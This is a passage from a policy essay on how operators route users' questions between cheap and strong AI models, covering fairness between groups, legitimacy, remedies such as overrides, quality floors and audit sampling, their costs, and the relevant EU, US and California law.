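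Competition is another exception. Piller describes two firms that would each rather see a public resource go to neither of them than lose it to the other in a lottery. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker agent might have got better prices if everyone had used it, so taking the stronger agents away might not have been a pure loss.

### Is a cheap service better than none?

Operators can argue that the alternative to cheap processing is no service at all. The trials at Penda's clinics modestly support this argument, since an inexpensive model improved the records but did not clearly improve patients' health. The argument is strongest for a charity or clinic that has already spent all its money.

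The argument that a cheap service is better than nothing is weaker when the service replaces something. Suppose group B used to call a helpline whose staff got 12% of answers wrong, and the operator closes it when it opens a chatbot that gets 20% wrong. The chatbot is better than no service, but group B would have no service without it only because the operator closed the helpline. Some people in group B may still be better off, such as those who could never get through on the phone, so a fair comparison has to include the calls that nobody answered.

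The reply also doesn't show that the operator divided its better service fairly, even if it shows that people are better off with the cheap service than without it. A landlord who repairs the roof over half of a building makes nobody worse off, but tenants in the other half can still ask why their part wasn't repaired.

### When everyone gains but one group gains least

The equal lottery lowers everyone's risk of an error before the draw, from 10% to 9.2% for a person in A and from 20% to 19.6% for a person in B. Everyone has the same one-in-ten chance of getting the strong model, but people in B gain half as much from it, which may give them grounds to complain.

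If the operator gave all the calls to B instead of using the lottery, each person's risk would fall by 3.6 points to 16% in B and rise by 0.8 points to 10% in A. Each person in B therefore has 4.5 times as much at stake as each person in A. B has the stronger complaint if we compare people one at a time, but A has the stronger complaint if we add up everyone's errors, because it has nine times as many members.

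Broome gives weight to both ways of counting. On the theory that Piller describes, many small claims can't add up against a larger one when judging what is fair, but the total good still matters and can override fairness. Since giving everything to B causes 3.6 more errors than the lottery, an operator would need to value fairness quite highly to do so, unless errors in B also do more harm.

The reason for the smaller gain matters too. If B's questions are about rare diseases that nobody understands well, the company may have done nothing wrong. Parfit distinguishes people who think inequality is bad however it arises from people who object only when someone has acted unjustly. Only the first group would think the inequality is bad in this case. If B writes in Urdu and the strong model does badly because its developer collected few Urdu examples, both groups could object. The developer could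 have spread the same effort more evenly, as Paganelli and colleagues did with training examples for their predictors.

Maximising total benefit is hard on people like those in group B. They already get a worse service, and because the strong model does less for them, it goes to other people's cases. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses a parallel in medicine, the Oregon plan for rationing health care and how it treated people with disabilities. If a year with a disability counts for less than a healthy year, saving a disabled person's life can look like a smaller benefit.

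The comparison also depends on the starting point. If the operator had used no strong model before, giving all the calls to A lowers A's error rate by 0.9 points and does nothing for B, so B misses out. But suppose the operator used to give everyone the strong model, with error rates of 2% for A and 16% for B, and then cut back to 100 calls, all for A. A's error rate rises by 7.1 points to 9.1%, and B's rises by 4 points to 20%, so A appears to lose more. The final policy is the same either way. An operator who wants to look generous to B can choose the second starting point, so people should ask which starting point is the real one.

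B's complaint is therefore strongest when the operator caused the difference and a feasible alternative would help B's members a lot while leaving each person elsewhere only slightly worse off. The complaint is also stronger if both groups pay the same price, because B then gets half the improvement for the same money.

### Would an undisclosed router be legitimate?

People disagree about all of these principles, and an operator can't wait for philosophers to settle them. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for making such decisions legitimately, with health insurers in mind:

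- *Publicity.* People can find out what the limits are and the reasons for them.
- *Relevant reasons.* The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing limited resources.
- *Appeals.* People can challenge a decision, and the organisation revises its rules when better evidence or arguments come up.
- *Enforcement.* Someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

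If the medication helpline uses a router and tells nobody, it fails the publicity condition. It then fails most of the other conditions too, because patients can't appeal against a ranking they don't know exists, and an outside regulator can't enforce rules about a router it doesn't know about.

The router's reasons might still be relevant. It could send questions to Sol when Sol is much more likely to be right, or when a mistake would be dangerous, and most patients would accept both reasons. They could also accept a shared budget as a reason, because the money saved on one question can pay for another. They would be less likely to accept a router that sent lithium questions to Luna because patients on lithium seldom complain. If the router is secret, patients can't tell which of these reasons the hospital used.

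A good reason for treating cases differently doesn't make up for hiding it. In 2025, OpenAI moved distressed ChatGPT users to a more careful model. Many people would accept its reason, but the app didn't notify those users, so some subscribers suspected a secret downgrade. ChatGPT's current division by plan is more open, since anyone can look up which plan gets which model.

Operators' one respectable argument for keeping some details private is that people will game the rules. Persad and colleagues report that some American transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs. Routers can be easier to fool. Kassem and colleagues switched almost all of their test routers' decisions to the strong model by adding mathematical or coding words. This is a reason to keep the exact triggers private, but it doesn't justify hiding that a router exists, what it ranks people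 by, or how often each group gets a wrong answer. Persad and colleagues warn that a system may lose its legitimacy if it conceals its principles to avoid complaints.

Appeals are harder to arrange for a chatbot than for an insurer. A $1.50 human review of every 0.03-cent answer makes little sense. For most messages, a second answer from the strong model would be a reasonable appeal and would cost about 0.6 cents at list prices. But a patient who believes a wrong answer won't ask for one. Someone whose benefits are stopped, by contrast, knows that something has happened to them and has enough at stake to justify a human review.

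An operator could meet all four conditions and still treat group B badly. It could publish a rule that gives every call to A, explain that this prevents the most errors, hear appeals and open its records to auditors. Persad and colleagues accept that legitimacy requires a fair procedure, but they argue that a fair procedure isn't enough to make an allocation just. The operator still has to defend the rule to the people in B.

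## What would protect people whose cases get cheaper processing, and what would it cost?

An operator can protect people in its cheaper tier by overriding the router for certain topics, setting a minimum quality for each group, rechecking a random sample of cases, giving a second answer to anyone who asks, or disclosing which model answered. Some of these measures cost almost nothing, while others can cost more than the operator saved by sorting cases.

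### Sending named topics to the strong model

The most direct remedy is an override, a fixed rule like those some routers already have for high-stakes topics. The hospital's helpline could have one for drug interactions, and a welfare office one for messages about losing benefits.

The savings formula gives the price. At a price ratio of 25, with 5% of requests going to the strong model, routing makes the service about 11.4 times cheaper. If an override raises that share to 10%, the figure becomes

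R = 25 / (0.10 × 25 + 0.90) ≈ 7.4.

The operator still saves 86% of the cost of always using the strong model, down from 91%, but its bill rises by 55%. Raising Sol's share of quick answers from 5% to 10% would cost the helpline about $2.85 more a month for its 10,000 questions. A service that answers a billion questions a week would pay $285,000 more each week.

The benefit depends on how much better the strong model is at the topic. Suppose again that Luna makes a factual error in 6% of answers about medicines and Sol in 5%. Moving 500 questions to Sol then prevents 5 errors, at 57 cents per error, and leaves 25. A pharmacist would probably catch more errors, but at $1.50 per question the hospital would pay at least $750. The rule could also set a standard for the answers instead of naming a model. The hospital could then use Luna with long reasoning, which is cheaper, if tests showed that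 the answers were as good.

Somebody has to name the topics in advance. Pharmacists can list dangerous combinations of medicines, and benefits advisers know which letters people must not ignore. But a patient may ask about a painkiller without mentioning that they take lithium, or use a brand name or a language that the list leaves out. The list also can't include dangers that nobody has noticed yet. It is therefore most likely to miss people who have unusual problems or describe them in unusual ways.

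American health regulations already use general criteria, instead of a list of topics, to determine which machine translations a human must review. Under the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), health programmes that receive federal money may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. These criteria can cover dangers that a list would miss, but a clinic that translates thousands of messages still needs a person or a program to decide which ones are critical.

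A router may not be good enough to make that decision. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* tested eight small models on four sets of questions. Picking a model that answered correctly whenever one existed would have beaten the best single model by 10 to 31 percentage points. The best router that saw only the question achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain. On school mathematics, it gained 1.5 points out of a possible 20. No router could have achieved all of the remaining gain, because some of it came from models guessing correctly by luck. Larger models might also be easier to route between. Still, an operator that knows a topic is dangerous has good reason to write a rule for it instead of relying on the router to detect it.

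### The cost of a minimum for each group

A segment floor, the minimum quality for each group, costs little for a small group and a lot for a large one. If the operator picks requests at random within a group, the share it has to send to the strong model is

(floor − cheap model's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy − cheap model's accuracy).

Suppose the cheap model gets 80% of a group's questions right, the strong model gets 90% right, and the accuracy floor is 88%. The operator has to send 80% of the group's questions to the strong model. If the group sends 2% of all requests, and none of them went to the strong model before, the strong model's share of all requests rises from 5% to 6.6%. Routing now makes the service 9.7 times cheaper instead of 11.4. If groups like this sent half of all requests, the strong model's share would rise to 45%, and the service would be only 2.1 times cheaper.

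A router that can predict which of the group's questions the cheap model will get wrong can meet the accuracy floor with fewer calls to the strong model. But no router can meet a floor higher than the strong model's accuracy. The operator would then have to find a better model, pay people to review the answers, or stop serving the group. A regulator that imposed floors would therefore need to count refusals as well as wrong answers. Otherwise, an operator could meet its floor for Urdu by refusing to answer questions in Urdu.

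Floors are still better targeted than equal quotas of strong-model calls, which mostly helped English speakers in the four-language test by Hossen and colleagues. But an operator can't enforce a floor without knowing how often each group gets a wrong answer.

### How many cases to recheck

Complaints and appeals don't reveal most of the errors in lightly processed cases, so the operator has to look for them by having someone carefully check a random sample of those cases.

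An operator that checks 299 random cases and finds no errors can be 95% sure that its error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that *n* random cases were all correct would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The table gives the sample sizes for other error limits and their cost at $1.50 per human check.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases to check, with no errors found | Cost |
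|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $89 |
| 1% | 299 | $449 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $4,493 |

A limit of 1% is strict for recipe suggestions but loose for missed poisonings, where the last row makes more sense.

These are minimum sample sizes, and a good service can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. To allow for one error, an operator has to plan for 473 cases, and for two errors, 628. It also has to choose the number of cases before it starts, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, it can no longer be 95% sure that the error rate is below the limit.

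Having Sol recheck 299 of Luna's answers would cost about $1.80 instead of $449. But the recheck only finds answers where the two models disagree, so it would miss an error about lithium that both make. A compromise that costs less than having people check every answer is to have them check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Human checkers can also be wrong, as the doctors who rated Penda's notes showed when they disagreed with each other.

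Rechecking comes too late for some people. A welfare office can restore a payment, but a patient needs the right answer before taking the tablets. Rechecking one case in a hundred also corrects only about one error in a hundred. It helps much more if the operator uses the errors it finds to look for similar ones. For example, a hospital that finds one wrong answer about lithium should search its records for every question about lithium, contact those patients, and add the topic to its override.

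### Groups too small to sample

If a group sends 2% of the requests, only about 6 of the 299 cases in an overall sample will come from it, which is too few to learn much about it. The operator needs another 299 cases for each group it wants to check, so checking 20 languages takes 5,980 cases and costs about $9,000.

Even this may not be enough. If all 20 languages had an error rate of 1%, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. The usual correction, which *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* applies to its own comparisons, divides the allowed 5% risk among the tests. Each language then needs 597 cases without an error, which raises the total to 11,940 cases and about $18,000. The hospital probably can't afford this, though a company with a billion users easily can.

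For a small language community, the bigger obstacle is having too few cases. If the helpline gets 40 questions a month in Urdu, it needs seven and a half months to collect 299. By then the operator may have changed the model, as OpenAI did two months after it made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default. If the hospital checked all 80 questions from two months and found no errors, it could be 95% sure only that the error rate was below about 3.7%.

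The hospital would be checking every Urdu question anyway, so it would do better to have a pharmacist check them before the answers go out. At $1.50 each, this costs $60 a month. Hospitals that use the same model could also pool their results, but only if their patients ask similar questions, or they could share a set of test questions written by Urdu speakers.

Operators can detect language from the message itself, but they usually don't have data on race, disability or education. There are good reasons not to collect it. A list of users by ethnicity or illness can leak, and the organisation that holds it can use it to treat people worse.

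The EU has tried to deal with this problem through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July and amended the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. It allows companies and public bodies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation adds that this permission does not oblige operators that use high-risk systems, or anyone involved with other AI systems, to look for bias, so an operator can leave it unused and remain unaware of how its router treats minorities.

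An auditor can avoid using personal data by sending the same question in several languages or dialects, as Koul did with routers. This test shows how the system handles differences in wording, but not which questions people in each group ask.

### A second answer on request

Escalation on request gives people a stronger model or a human when they ask for one. It uses information the operator doesn't have. For example, a patient may notice that an answer ignores half of what they wrote. But it mostly helps people who already suspect the answer is bad.

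Suppose that 200 of the helpline's 10,000 monthly answers are wrong, and that a tenth of the people with a wrong answer ask for a second one, as do 3% of those with a right answer. The hospital then makes 314 extra calls to Sol, which cost about $1.90 in total and correct 20 errors if Sol is right every time. Rechecking 314 answers at random would find only about 6 errors. Requests are a good way to find errors, but 180 people still keep their wrong answers. If nobody who asked about lithium had reason to doubt the answer, all of them are among the 180.

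The available figures suggest that few people ask for more careful processing. People appealed only about 0.2% of American health insurance denials and 7% of Michigan's fraud cases. Before ChatGPT had a router, Plus subscribers were more than seven times as likely as free users to use reasoning models. This is limited evidence that paying users are more likely to use a choice when they have one, but the difference could reflect skill, interest or access, since subscribers had higher limits and probably used ChatGPT for harder work. None of these figures are broken down by income, education or language, and an operator would need that information before relying on requests to protect its most vulnerable users.

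Operators can make it easier to ask for a more careful review. A chatbot could show a "Check this with a stronger model" button under every answer about medicines, so that users don't have to know that a stronger model exists. Letters refusing benefits or insurance claims could include a phone number, which the Robodebt letters lacked, and a one-line way to request a review. Operators could also review all refusals above a certain amount without waiting for a request.

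### Naming the model that answered

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. An app can show "Answered by GPT-6 Luna" under a reply for almost nothing, and a welfare office can state in its letters that no official read the claim.

The model's name alone is of little use to most people. Someone who sees "Luna" has to know that Sol exists, that it does better on some questions, and whether theirs is one of them. A more useful label would describe the consequence, for example that this model makes about a fifth more factual errors than the paid one on medical questions. Even then, a free user can't switch to Sol without paying, so the label mainly helps them decide whether to check the answer with a pharmacist. The label could also become an advertisement for the paid plan, because every free answer would carry a hint that it might be wrong.

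Disclosure is more useful to people who study the system. If each answer came with a record of the model, the amount of reasoning and the checks that ran, researchers could compare the service that different groups get, and a patient's lawyer could find out what happened in one case. Outsiders would still have to trust the record, because they can't reliably detect a secret switch to cheaper processing.

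### What the law requires in December 2026

The main laws on automated decisions mostly regulate the final decision. They cover the choice of a cheaper model only in special cases, and none of them was written with model routers in mind.

| Law | Choice of a cheaper model | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a score largely settles the outcome | Yes, if it is fully automated and has serious effects |
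| EU AI Act | In a few areas, such as emergency triage | Yes, for high-risk uses, from December 2027 |
| US Section 1557 rule | Probably, if the tool supports clinical decisions and the effect is discriminatory | Yes, if it is discriminatory |
| California's SB 1120 | Only if it leads software to deny, delay or change care | Yes, for denials based on medical necessity |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, a contract that requires the processing, and a law that authorises it. Organisations that use an exception need safeguards, which may include having a human step in when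 the person asks. Having a human step in this way is a form of escalation on request and has the same weakness.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, extended Article 22 to some scores. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and banks used the result to decide on loans. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. It reasoned, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and that treating the score as mere preparation for the decision would have left a gap in people's protection.

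By that reasoning, a priority score could count as a decision if it nearly determines the outcome. The British visa grades would probably not have qualified on this ground, because officials approved almost half of the red applications. A system that flags claims for a doctor to reject in 1.2 seconds comes much closer to qualifying. Sending a chatbot question to Luna instead of Sol is much further from qualifying than either, because the choice has no legal effect and doesn't determine an outcome. If a welfare office used a model to refuse claims without human involvement, Article 22 would apply to the refusals whether the model was cheap or the best available.

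Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that final negotiations could start only after the European Parliament had agreed on its own position, so the existing article remains in force for now.

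The AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, including many that decide on public benefits, credit, health insurance, visas and asylum. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union has postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses above, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

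The duties apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An insurer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether replacing a strong model with a cheap one is a significant change.

The AI Act classes some sorting software as high-risk, including software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients. But it exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. An operator could argue that a router qualifies for this exemption because it only picks which model will assess the claim. The court rejected a similar argument about SCHUFA's score, but under a different law.

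In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The detailed rule, in the eCFR, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", which it defines as any tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that these include flowcharts for triage, so the rule covers sorting as well as final decisions and could well apply to the hospital's router. National origin includes a group's linguistic characteristics, which could help a patient who got worse care because they wrote in Urdu.

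The rule requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, age or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A router that measures only message length has no such input, so these duties probably don't apply to it, even if it sends people who are learning English to a weaker model. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but it can be enforced only after someone discovers the problem.

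A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes the government's June notice about the ruling. The ruling left the section on decision tools in place.

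The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains health insurers' duties under SB 1120, a 2024 state law. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may make that judgement. The software must consider the patient's own medical history where relevant, and can't rely solely on data about a group. Insurers must review its performance periodically and open it to inspection.

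Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), ordinary staff may approve a request, but only a qualified professional may deny or modify one. Insurers can therefore save money by approving claims quickly, but have to spend it on denials, where a mistake would hurt the patient. This is a sensible way to divide careful processing, but neither document sets a minimum time for the professional's review, so doctors could still sign denials as quickly as Cigna's did, at 1.2 seconds each.

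None of these laws does much to protect a free chatbot user, because Luna's answer about ibuprofen and lithium is advice, not a decision about the user's rights, and OpenAI is not the user's hospital or insurer.

### What operators can say against this

Operators can often rightly object to the cost of human review. At $120 an hour, spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have cost $3 million, or $10 per denial, which could exceed the value of a small claim. When it does, the insurer can pay the claim without review, which California's law allows. The objection is much weaker for model calls, since the helpline's override costs less than $3 a month.

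If the word "lithium" gets free users the strong model, some will game the override by adding it to their essay questions. Each abuse costs the operator about half a cent, so this matters only if many people do it or the strong model is short of capacity. The operator can limit how many overrides an account gets for requests that turn out not to be medical, while still sending real medical questions to the strong model. Gaming is less of a worry in benefits and insurance, because a dishonest claimant gains nothing from a more careful review.

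Careful processing can also be slower, and some people prefer a quick answer, as OpenAI reportedly found with its router. Delay can also be dangerous in a possible poisoning. The helpline could immediately tell the patient not to take another tablet yet and to seek emergency help if they are shaking or confused, then have Sol or a pharmacist answer the question. Most requests would not trigger the override and would be as fast as before.

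The most serious objection is that companies might offer less for free. A company that had to pay for a pharmacist whenever a free user mentioned medicine would probably block such questions, and people without a doctor would lose the most. Requiring a stronger model is far less likely to make companies cut free service. At the list prices above, it adds about 0.03 cents per question on average, which a company could cover by giving slightly fewer long answers to trivial requests. A small charity may not be able to afford even that, but a rule that allowed any model meeting the standard would let it keep its service open.
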